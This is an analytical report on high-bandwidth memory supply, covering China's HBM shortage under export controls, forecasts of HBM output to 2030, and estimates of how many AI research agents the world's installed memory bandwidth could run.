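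In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Its sources put the yield at 20–30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and one of them said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. If both companies measure yield in the same way, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK Hynix for each one that works.

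Estimates of China's HBM output for 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. An AI Frontiers article put output from all Chinese makers at about 7 million stacks, enough for 600,000 chips. The article calls them dies, but its arithmetic works only if they are stacks. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 950DTs, with four stacks each, implies about 1 million stacks.

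The reports from late 2026 make the highest estimate very unlikely. Even Epoch's estimate may be too high, since it assumes CXMT was using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of the year, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Epoch also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, so HBM3E wafers started in the autumn would add nothing to chip output in 2026. For Epoch's estimate to be right, CXMT would have to have made a good deal of HBM3 earlier in the year.

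China has enough DRAM wafers to make far more HBM than it does. Patel and colleagues calculate that less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity could supply tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But in September 2025 CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines, and a year later its yields were still low. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, by contrast, can already make HBM with good yields and seem to be short mainly of DRAM wafers.

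### Smuggled stacks and imported chips

Some HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, two Taiwanese companies, supplied HBM attached to chips that didn't work. AI Frontiers describes such packages as simple processors with loosely attached memory that buyers could remove in China. Because the companies' revenues returned to normal, SemiAnalysis believes this route closed in 2025.

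Epoch uses the same revenue figures to estimate how much HBM came in this way. It treats unusually high sales as smuggling and converts them to gigabytes at $15 per GB, but calls the result highly speculative. That price may be too low, since TrendForce's average for 2026 works out to about $13 per GB worldwide, and Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the distributors charged $40 per GB, the smuggled memory in Epoch's estimate for 2026 would be enough for only 30,000 chips instead of 80,000. However, the distributors may have charged less than the final buyers paid, with other middlemen taking the difference.

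Legal imports of complete chips could bring in much more HBM. The January 2026 rule limits H200 exports to China to half of cumulative US sales, and Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that this could allow up to 1 million chips. A million H200s would carry 141 million GB of HBM, about 1.6 times as much as all the Ascends in Epoch's estimate for 2026. The limit doesn't show how many H200s China actually received. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips were outselling NVIDIA's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Either way, Chinese chipmakers' output is an incomplete measure of how much AI the country can run.

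### Memory compared with logic

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues compared how many Ascend chips Huawei could make with its available HBM to how many it could make if it had enough HBM for every processor die.

| Year | Limited by HBM | Limited by processor dies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1,175,000 |
| 2026 | About 300,000, from Chinese HBM alone | Over 5 million |

The figure of 5 million assumes that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new processor dies, could devote a large share of its capacity to them. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 40% of the dies worked, making 5 million chips in a year would take about 26,000 wafers a month. SMIC was expected to have capacity for 60,000 a month on its most advanced processes in 2026, but it also makes phone chips and processors for Huawei's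 rivals. Even with only a quarter of those 26,000 wafers a month, Huawei could make about four times as many chips as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM would allow.

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch's later estimate, but their chip forecast was too low if Epoch's figure of 1.5 million is right. Huawei had more of its stockpile left than they expected, and it put slower memory in half of its chips. They had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading language models or for running models at large scale.

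The shortage thus seems to have limited the number of chips with HBM much more than the total number of chips. For inference, this mainly reduced decode capacity.

### What the episode can show

Some evidence for a memory limit doesn't depend on these models. In trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. It would have had more reason to request that access if processor dies had been scarcer than memory. Sources told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase output.

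Prices are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier. Reuters' sources attributed the increase to the cost of HBM. But the price of the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, had also risen by about 30% since the start of the year. The worldwide rise in DRAM prices and strong demand for Chinese AI chips could explain much of both increases.

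The effect of the HBM restrictions is hard to isolate, mainly because the United States also restricted processors and factory tools. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Its HBM stockpile could supply a similar number, 1.6 million, and SemiAnalysis expected both stocks to run out within about a year. Either shortage could have caused a fall in output after that. Huawei's 950 also has much smaller processor dies than the 910C, probably because SMIC gets poor yields on large dies, so processors were a constraint too.

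The timing is also unclear, because the stockpile delayed most of the rule's effect until 2026. No similar country kept its HBM supply, so researchers have to compare Huawei's output with a model of what it would otherwise have made. SemiAnalysis and AI Frontiers, which supply many of the estimates, both argue for tighter controls.

ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* attributes China's lag in HBM more to earlier underinvestment than to export controls. That underinvestment could explain why CXMT had so little HBM to offer when imports stopped. This doesn't weaken the case that Huawei was short of memory, but it means China's shortage is weak evidence of how fast an experienced HBM maker could expand.

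### Does a shortage speed up domestic supply?

Opponents of the controls can argue that cutting off imports guarantees customers for Chinese memory makers. CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E even though its yields are so low that it would struggle to sell the memory to customers who could buy SK Hynix's. XMC, a smaller memory maker, is also starting HBM production. Three Chinese equipment companies are developing tools to assemble HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

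The shortage has probably sped up China's work on its own HBM, but some of that work began before the controls had taken full effect. CXMT started developing HBM3E as early as 2024. The restrictions on chipmaking tools, however, slow this work. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 but would then find it harder to expand production or move to newer generations.

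If CXMT's expansion goes as SemiAnalysis expects, memory will limit Huawei less. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's supply of usable HBM will fall from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, because Huawei can't get TSMC's newest processes. By 2028, more memory alone would help Huawei much less. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, which Epoch considers implausible, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as NVIDIA.

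A shortage also gives Chinese AI companies a reason to design models that need less memory. DeepSeek's compressed cache is the best-known example, but it predates the HBM rule. The company introduced it with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, when US limits on AI chips were already in force. Chinese companies publish many of their designs, so operators with NVIDIA chips can use the same methods to serve more requests with the HBM they have.

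## Forecasts of growth in HBM output

Forecasts for memory made in 2026 range from a shortage that outlasts 2030 to a glut by 2028. Much of the disagreement is about demand. HBM output itself depends on three quantities, which memory makers can change at different speeds:

HBM bits = wafers given to HBM × bits per wafer × yield

In this formula, bits per wafer means the number of bits a wafer would supply if nothing failed, and yield is the share of those bits that ends up in working stacks. If in one year a maker allocates 30% more wafers to HBM, fits 10% more bits on each and raises its yield from 65% to 75%, its HBM output grows by about 65% (1.30 × 1.10 × 1.15).

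Total bandwidth is the number of stacks times the bandwidth of each, so a new generation of HBM can raise it without more DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM4's share of shipments to rise from 31% in 2026 to 51% in 2027. If every stack holds 36 GB, HBM4 runs at 2.4 TB/s as in NVIDIA's Rubin, and all other HBM runs at 1 TB/s as in the GB300, the average bandwidth per stack rises by 20%. A 50–60% rise in bits would then mean an 80–90% rise in total bandwidth.

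That gain depends on new products arriving on time. TrendForce expects the pins in Rubin Ultra's memory to run at 14–16 Gb/s if HBM4E passes its tests on schedule, and at only 11–12 Gb/s if NVIDIA has to use improved HBM4 instead. A stack would deliver 3.6–4.1 TB/s in the first case and 2.8–3.1 TB/s in the second, about a quarter less bandwidth for the same number of bits.

### Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM

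Makers can raise HBM output soonest by switching wafers to it from ordinary DRAM. DRAMeXchange reports TrendForce's estimate that HBM will take 30% of the three makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2027, up from 22% at the end of 2026. The average share for the year would rise from about 20% in 2026 to 26% in 2027, which would give HBM about 30% more wafers even if the makers processed no more in total.

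A TrendForce analysis from early 2024, reposted by TechPowerUp, estimated that HBM takes over two quarters from starting the wafer to finishing the product, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5. Mike Howard, who follows memory markets at TechInsights, says that converting production lines takes several years, as do equipment deliveries and new factories. Both can be right, because a maker with spare stacking tools can redirect some wafers within months, but converting a large share of its lines means ordering machines and waiting for them.

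Switching a production line between products also reduces its output. DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) notes that makers were switching less often in 2026 to produce as many bits as possible.

Competition from buyers of other memory also limits HBM output, though less strictly. For much of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 earned more than a wafer of HBM, and TrendForce expects makers to divide their wafers according to the HBM prices they can negotiate. Kyung-Hyeon Kye, a former head of Samsung's chip business, expects Chinese expansion of DRAM production to begin easing the DDR5 shortage by late 2027, according to Outlook Respawn's *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027* (2026). If DDR5 became cheaper as a result, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have more reason to make HBM.

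### More bits from existing buildings

Makers can also replace equipment in their present factories to move to a denser DRAM process. SemiAnalysis calculates that a wafer on the 1c process produces about 70% more bits than one on 1a, two generations older, if the same share of dies work. That is about 30% per generation, or 14% a year with roughly two years between generations. The gain arrives late because a new process starts with low yields and a line produces less while engineers change its tools.

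The capacity of DRAM dies used to grow much faster. Ma and Patterson point out that 8-gigabit dies appeared in 2014 and that the industry will need more than ten years to quadruple that capacity. Earlier fourfold gains took three to six years, so annual growth has slowed from 26–59% to less than 15%. In their figures, the capacity of the largest HBM dies grows at a similar rate, from 1 GB in 2016 to 4 GB in 2026.

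HBM keeps only part of this improvement if its trade ratio rises as Micron expects, although faster stacks would still add bandwidth.

Memory makers can gain some floor space without new buildings. Micron said in June 2026 that makers were converting cleanrooms from flash to DRAM. They are also adding equipment for the later steps of HBM production, though Sean still describes both stacking lines and wafers as bottlenecks.

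### New factories

On its call that June, Micron listed the obstacles to new DRAM factories: long construction times, too few skilled tradespeople, complicated permits and the need for more electricity. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost of one memory factory at $15–20 billion. The makers' 2026 profits show that they have the money, but it can't get factories built much sooner.

Estimates of the time needed to add memory production capacity range from two to five years. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives at least two years to build and equip a plant. Samsung's management said more than three, according to an investor's notes (aaig, in *Samsung earnings call*). The chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, said that adding wafers and cleanroom space takes four to five years, KitGuru reported. These figures probably use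 different start and end points. A Micron executive quoted in Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last* said that the company had broken ground three years earlier on the Idaho factory due to open in mid-2027.

A factory that a maker approves in early 2027 would begin to affect supply in 2030 or later. DRAM wafer supply through 2029 therefore depends mostly on buildings that exist or are under construction. TrendForce expects the new plants to start raising output in the second half of 2027 and to raise it substantially in 2028.

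Micron expects industry-wide DRAM bit shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq. TweakTown cites growth of only 12% for 2027, but the two figures are consistent if the 12% refers to wafers. If manufacturers processed 12% more wafers, got 14% more bits from each, and lost about 6% of bits because more wafers went to HBM, total bits would rise by about 20%.

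SK Hynix aims to triple its chip output by 2034, PC Gamer reports, or about 15% growth a year. Bank of America's analysts think the company will fall well short of its expansion target for 2028, according to TechRadar. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2025) projects that DRAM will use nearly 21% of the chip industry's wafers by 2030, up from 16% in 2025. To reach that share, DRAM wafer use would have to grow 5–6% faster each year than the total.

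### TrendForce's figure for 2027

TrendForce forecasts that HBM bit shipments will rise 50–60% in 2027. This is the most useful published number for HBM supply because it measures bits instead of money and covers all makers.

The parts of the forecast are consistent with one another. TrendForce's shares imply that HBM will make up about 11% of all DRAM bits over 2027, up from 8.5% over 2026. Combined with Micron's figure for total DRAM growth, that gives a 58% rise in HBM bits. The wafer shares imply similar growth. If HBM's share of wafers rose by 30% and the total number of wafers by 10%, HBM would get 43% more wafers, which leaves only 5–12% to come from density and yield together.

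The assumed increase in output is cautious, since a rise in yields from 70% to 80% would by itself add more. But makers may lose some of the first half's gains in the second half of the year because of the switch to HBM4E.

### Shortage and glut forecasts compared

Most forecasts cover all DRAM or all memory rather than HBM alone. HBM can stay scarce while memory for phones becomes easier to buy, so a forecast of a balanced market may not apply to HBM.

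SK Hynix has made the longest forecast. Yang and Li reported in *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (July 2026) that its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected 2027 to bring the worst supply shortage in the industry's history and demand to exceed the company's capacity well into the next decade. In August, Kwak said he expected the crisis to last through 2030 and then fade gradually.

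Gartner's *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) also forecasts that DRAM supply will stay tight until 2030. Counterpoint's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) forecasts that new plants will make 2028 the turning point. IDC (2026) expects the imbalance between supply and demand to persist beyond 2027 in key parts of the market. According to Chiang (2026), the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027.

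The most specific demand forecast comes from the Korean brokerage Meritz Securities, which asked supply-chain companies about their plans (박 (2026), in *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?*). The views of UBS and Bloomberg Intelligence below come from tbreak. KOCPC's *Bloomberg dampens outlook* (2026) also covers the Bloomberg forecast. Chee (2026), in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*, relays the 60% figure from Nikkei Asia.

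| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | February | DRAM tight to 2030, no real relief before 2028 | AI demand, changes to production lines | Advises memory buyers |
| Counterpoint | March | Turning point in 2028 | New plants | Sells research |
| Nikkei Asia | April | Makers meet about 60% of demand by end of 2027 | Makers' expansion plans | News outlet |
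| IDC | June | Imbalance beyond 2027 in key segments | AI demand, makers' restraint | Sells research |
| SK Hynix | July | 2027 the worst year, demand above supply beyond 2030 | Own orders and capacity | Sells memory |
| UBS | About July | Undersupply until at least the second quarter of 2028 | Not stated | Serves investors |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | July | Shortage may have peaked in second quarter of 2026, possible oversupply by 2028 | Not stated | Serves investors |
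| Samsung | Summer | 2027 worse than 2026, shortage into 2028 | Time to build factories | Sells memory |
| TrendForce | August | HBM bits up 50–60% in 2027, still below demand | Wafer and demand estimates | Sells research |
| Meritz | August | Tight supply through 2028 | Buyers' plans | Serves investors |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | New DRAM capacity, changing demand | Sells research |
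| Micron | September | DRAM bits up by low 20s percent in 2027 and 2028, no end to shortage in sight | Own orders, industry plans | Sells memory |

All three sellers predict a long shortage. Kwak gave the July forecast on the day SK Hynix listed its shares in the United States and raised $26.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the chairman of Acer, the computer maker, accused suppliers of using public shortage forecasts to signal covertly about prices. The chairman has an interest too, because Acer buys memory and would gain from lower prices.

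TrendForce, IDC, UBS and Meritz agree with the makers that the shortage will continue in 2027, and the dates of the new factories support that forecast. Even Sigmaintell predicts a smaller gap rather than a surplus. Bloomberg Intelligence's view that the shortage peaked in spring 2026 looks weaker than it did in July, because DRAM prices were still rising in the autumn, although the increases have slowed sharply since July.

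The outlook for 2028 is much less certain. In June, Micron expected supply to improve gradually in 2028. By the end of September, it expected both 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than 2026, according to 鲍. It also expected HBM demand to keep growing faster than demand for other DRAM through 2028. Micron can see its customers' orders, but its forecast still changed this much in three months, which suggests that nobody knows 2028 demand well.

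Meritz reports that four companies plan to buy 95–100 billion gigabits of HBM in 2028: Broadcom 35–40 billion, NVIDIA 30 billion, Google 20 billion and AMD 10 billion. Market researchers such as Gartner had forecast about 55 billion for the whole market that year. But price and revenue forecasts from Goldman Sachs and TrendForce imply about 54 billion gigabits in 2027, so the 55 billion forecast for 2028 is probably out of date. The buyers' total may be too high, though, because Broadcom helps make Google's AI chips and some memory may be counted in both companies' plans.

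### Why memory swings between shortage and glut

The memory industry has a long history of booms and crashes. Fortune (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which prices jump, makers invest too much, the new supply floods the market, prices collapse and makers cut back. The delay in building factories drives the cycle, because demand may have changed by the time they open. Factories cost so much to build that their owners usually keep them running even when prices are low.

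TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025) puts memory inventories at 31 weeks of supply in the first quarter of 2023, during the last glut. Inventories were back to normal by 2024, and by November 2025 the industry had a major shortage of DRAM.

Small imbalances between supply and demand can cause large price swings. TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply would fall only 1–2% short of demand in 2026, even as prices roughly quadruple. This estimate seems to contradict SK Hynix's statement that customers want twice the HBM it can supply, and Nikkei Asia's figure of 60%. TrendForce probably counts what customers will buy at current prices, while the other figures include what they would like to have.

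On TrendForce's measure, a shortage could turn into a surplus within a year. Starting from a shortfall of 1.5%, supply growth of 22% and demand growth of 15% would produce a surplus of about 4.5%. This could happen without new factories. SemiAnalysis notes that makers keep moving to denser processes after demand weakens, so bit output keeps rising well into a downturn.

Several commentators expect the memory industry's cycle of shortage and glut to repeat. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors had begun to worry about oversupply from record spending on AI data centres. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis (Howell, 2026), names future overcapacity as a risk of the AI boom alongside the current shortages. In November, Castellano (2026) warned in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that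 the danger of a glut may come only when the new plants open. An observer named Shih told Fortune (2026) to expect the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude".

Forecasts of HBM output growth depend on AI spending, which Kye thinks may slow after 2028. TrendForce notes that some cloud companies already spend more cash than they bring in, and it calls their response to high memory prices a key unknown for 2027. Long-term contracts with deposits make a sudden collapse less likely than in earlier cycles, but they cover only part of memory makers' output.

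Fear of a glut gives memory makers a reason to expand slowly. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware in January that everyone in the chip industry was very concerned about overcapacity. IDC attributes the shortage partly to makers deliberately limiting output to put profit ahead of volume. If a shortfall of 1–2% goes with a fourfold rise in prices, a maker that raises output by a few percent could lose far more from lower prices than it gains from extra sales.

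Samsung's spending is mixed evidence of restraint in investment. S&P Global (2026) reports that the company invested 14.1 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, 31.5% less than analysts expected, while generating 91 trillion won in free cash flow. But Samsung plans to invest 84.4 trillion won over the whole year, so much of the spending may come later.

People who predict an HBM glut expect output to grow faster than demand, so for a year or two AI companies could buy all the memory they wanted at lower prices. The glut would hold back output only later, once the makers had cut their investment.

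### How earlier forecasts turned out

TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up 10% of all DRAM bits in 2025, twice its 2024 share (TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*). It later estimated that the share was about 8% at the end of 2025. Oversupply was a concern at the time of the forecast, but by the second half of 2025 AI chip designers were using nearly all the HBM available.

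Forecasts of a shortage in 2026 were more accurate. Samsung told analysts in October 2025 that demand that year would exceed its supply even after its planned expansion, according to The Star's *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output* (2025). Samsung was right, but DRAM prices then rose far more than forecasters had expected.

Micron's estimates of the HBM market were too low. In September 2025 it expected the market to reach $100 billion in 2030 (StatementDog's *美光科技 (MU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Three months later it predicted faster growth, which implied about $49 billion for 2026, but TrendForce's prices and volumes now suggest about $59 billion.

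Companies have been more accurate over short periods. Samsung predicted in the summer that its HBM4 sales would triple in the third quarter, and they slightly more than tripled.

Among the few forecasts that can be checked, TrendForce's forecast of volume was too high, while forecasts of prices and revenue were too low. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the industry can equip with HBM. Growth has also slowed as the industry has become larger. In early 2024, TrendForce expected HBM bit supply to rise by about 260% in one year.

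### Three growth paths to 2030

The paths below are illustrations calculated with the growth formula, not published forecasts. They start from TrendForce's average wafer share for 2026 and a yield of 70%, near the middle of the figures reported for HBM4. They include only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron because Downing reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

| | 2026 | Low, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | High, 2030 |
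|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in all DRAM wafers, per year | | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 20% | 28% | 36% | 45% |
| Growth in bits per HBM wafer before losses, per year | | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Yield | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| HBM bits shipped (2026 = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| HBM shipped (billion GB) | 4.4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| Bandwidth shipped (2026 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 14.6 |

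The starting figure of 4.4 billion GB comes from dividing the 6.8 billion GB implied for 2027 by 1.55, to account for growth of 55%. For bandwidth, the low path assumes that every stack sold in 2030 matches the HBM4 in Rubin. The other two paths assume twelve-high HBM4E stacks with 48 GB and 4 TB/s each. Bits grow by an average of 16%, 38% and 63% a year on the three paths, and bandwidth by 32%, 66% and 96%.

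Growth would vary from year to year. The next table shows cases with a rise of 40%, 55% or 60% in 2027 and steady growth afterwards.

| HBM bits shipped per year (2026 = 1) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 1.55 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| High | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

In the low path, HBM4E yields are lower than expected in 2027. AI spending weakens in 2028, and HBM makers leave new cleanrooms partly empty. Larger dies cancel the benefit of denser processes. Output still grows about 9% a year after 2027, because the makers finish some of the plants they have started.

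The middle path uses TrendForce's forecast for 2027, after which growth slows to 33% a year. The number of HBM wafers would have to increase by about 27% a year over the four years. This path fits the current evidence best because the buildings are under way and Micron expects HBM demand to outgrow the rest of the market through 2028. Its weakest assumption is that the makers will equip those buildings without a long pause.

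The high path assumes that nearly everything goes well. All three makers would have to start increasing DRAM wafer production immediately at the rate implied by SK Hynix's 2034 target. HBM wafer production would grow 41% a year, so stacking lines would have to expand every year by about as much as the 42% that TrendForce expects at Samsung and SK Hynix by the end of 2027. The industry would also need about five times as many base dies and packaging positions for stacks as in 2026. Growth could match this path in a few good years, but it seems unlikely to do so four years in a row.

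Ordinary DRAM, the kind used in phones and computers, would have more wafers in 2030 than in 2026 in every path. Even in the high path, it would have 20% more. If AI companies outbid other buyers until HBM used 60% of wafers instead of 45%, HBM output would reach about nine times its 2026 level, and ordinary DRAM would have 13% fewer wafers than in 2026.

HBM output in 2028 is about 54, 72 or 92 billion gigabits on the three paths. Meritz reports that four companies alone plan to buy more than the highest of these amounts. If those plans are real and don't overlap much, HBM will still be short in 2028 even if output grows very fast. There would be no such shortage on the low path, which assumes that AI companies cut their spending. They would then abandon many of those purchases, and HBM output would grow slowly for lack of buyers.

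## Estimates of how many AI researchers could run at once

An AI researcher here means an AI instance that works on a research task by itself. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 could read their HBM at about 70 million TB/s in total. Dividing that figure by the bandwidth one instance needs gives a first estimate of how many AI researchers could run at once.

### Installed bandwidth

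Epoch AI estimates the memory bandwidth sold each quarter by multiplying the number of chips sold of each type by that type's bandwidth. The data covers NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI checks its NVIDIA sales estimates against the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell processors by October 2025.

NVIDIA doesn't separate H100 sales from H200 sales in its accounts, although the H200 has 76% more memory and reads it faster. Epoch therefore models the shift from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve, fitted to six pieces of public evidence. For example, H200s were a very small share of shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and a majority by the fourth quarter.

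Epoch gives a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million TB/s, and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. The interval comes only from varying assumptions about which versions of each chip customers bought, so the real uncertainty is larger. The total includes chips still in storage or already retired, and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras.

Memory bandwidth has grown faster than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

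Based on supply figures, growth in total HBM bandwidth seems to be slowing. If makers ship 4.4 billion GB in 2026 in stacks of 36 GB, and 31% of it is HBM4, they will add about 175 million TB/s. That would bring the total to about 245 million TB/s, or 3.5 times the 2025 figure. The 6.8 billion GB implied for 2027 would add about 320 million TB/s, bringing the total to 2.3 times the 2026 figure. Both growth rates are probably a little high, because stacks take months to reach a working chip and some are lost in packaging.

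### From bandwidth to instances

In the earlier example, an H100 running Qwen3-32B served eight requests of 8,000 tokens at 42 tokens per second each. Each instance used about 0.42 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so 70 million TB/s would support about 170 million instances. The table adjusts that estimate one step at a time, keeping the speed at 42 tokens per second.

| Step | Assumption | TB/s per instance | Instances |
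|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Qwen3-32B, 8,000 tokens, eight requests per H100 | 0.42 | 170 million |
| Long research context | The same model with 128,000 tokens, on large groups of chips | 1.3 | 52 million |
| Compressed cache | Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens, on 72-chip racks | 0.20 | 350 million |
| Frontier model | Four times the bandwidth of Kimi K2.6 | 0.8 | 88 million |
| Real utilisation | Chips achieve 30% of their rated bandwidth | 2.7 | 26 million |
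| Inference share | Half of all chips | 2.7 | 13 million |
| One laboratory | 9% of the world's chips | 2.7 | 1.2 million |

Research agents need long contexts to hold code, papers and experimental results. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that agents mostly reread earlier text. Qwen3-32B's cache is about 32 GB at 128,000 tokens. Reading it 42 times a second takes 1.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, even in a large group of chips where the weights add little.

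A bigger model doesn't necessarily need more bandwidth per instance. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, but its compressed cache takes up about 35 KB per token, or 4.5 GB for the same text. When thousands of requests share one copy of the weights, each instance needs 0.20 TB/s. The world's chips could therefore run nearly seven times as many instances of Kimi as of Qwen3-32B at this length.

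The strongest private models probably need more bandwidth than Kimi does, but their makers don't publish the models' sizes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. It assumes that half of OpenAI's price is gross profit and that Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then be about four times as expensive to run, and the table assumes that it also uses about four times as much bandwidth. This is the weakest step in the estimate, because the running cost also includes arithmetic and the profit margins are guesses.

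The 30% utilisation figure comes from the same study, which fitted a model of inference to benchmark results. The figure includes time chips spend communicating with one another.

Half is only a round assumption for the share of chips that do inference. Forkast cites a July 2026 figure of 47% for inference's share of AI workloads, but its share of chips may differ.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world had 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of its AI computing power. If each of these chips counts as 2.3 H100s, the world total was about 19.5 million H100s, and OpenAI's share was about 9%. This share may grow, because OpenAI's computing power increased about fourfold in 2025 while the global stock tripled, according to Epoch AI.

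The final 1.2 million instances would also have to serve OpenAI's roughly one billion users. If a tenth of the instances did research, OpenAI could have run about 120,000 AI researchers at the end of 2025.

Two pieces of evidence suggest the number could be higher. Speculative decoding, which the table leaves out, can triple decode output when bandwidth is the limit. SemiAnalysis's AgentX test ran 384 coding sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s, or about 0.17 TB/s per session. That is a quarter of what the table would give for Kimi at 30% utilisation. However, those sessions often paused while tools ran, and 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) notes that today's agents spend most of their time waiting for a person's next command. AI researchers that work unattended for days would keep the chips busier.

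### Serving Kimi K2.6 on every GB200 and GB300

Epoch's Kimi study, published in May 2026, accounts for the computation that inference requires as well as the memory. It estimates how many tokens per second the world's 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72 chips. It assumes that each weight takes up half a byte, each number in the cache takes up one byte, and each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

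For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, prefill takes a GB200 rack about 1 ms of arithmetic. In decode, reading the 500 GB of weights 1,000 times takes about 870 ms, and reading the caches adds about 0.5 ms per request. An operator can overlap the two phases by doing prefill for new requests while decode waits for memory. The rack's output then rises with batch size up to about 870 requests. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and a larger batch only slows each user down.

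Longer inputs bring the rack to that limit sooner, because the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the input length while the cache grows only linearly. At 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic becomes the limiting factor at about 130 requests.

Epoch then fitted three corrections to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design. On average, the uncorrected model had predicted five times the measured output, although the error was smaller at high output. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 ms per token. The last column below divides Epoch's totals by 35 tokens per second.

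| Input and output tokens | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The input in the last row is 16 times as long as in the first, but output is 40 times lower. Most of the difference comes from prefill, because the study treats every request as a single turn, in which the model processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch to produce 1,000 new ones. An agent that keeps its cache between turns avoids nearly all of this work. If memory bandwidth were then the only limit, running at 30% of the rated bandwidth would allow about 1.7 billion tokens per second, enough for 47 million instances.

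When agents process long texts without stored caches, extra memory bandwidth would barely increase the number that can run at once. Extra memory capacity could help by letting operators keep more caches. HBM limits the number of agents mainly when operators already manage their caches well.

Epoch expects long-run growth in serving capacity to depend on whichever input grows more slowly, memory bandwidth or arithmetic. With bandwidth growing 4.1 times a year and arithmetic 3.4 times, it projects that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size will grow 3.4 times a year at all three text lengths. On that projection, arithmetic would become a tighter limit than memory.

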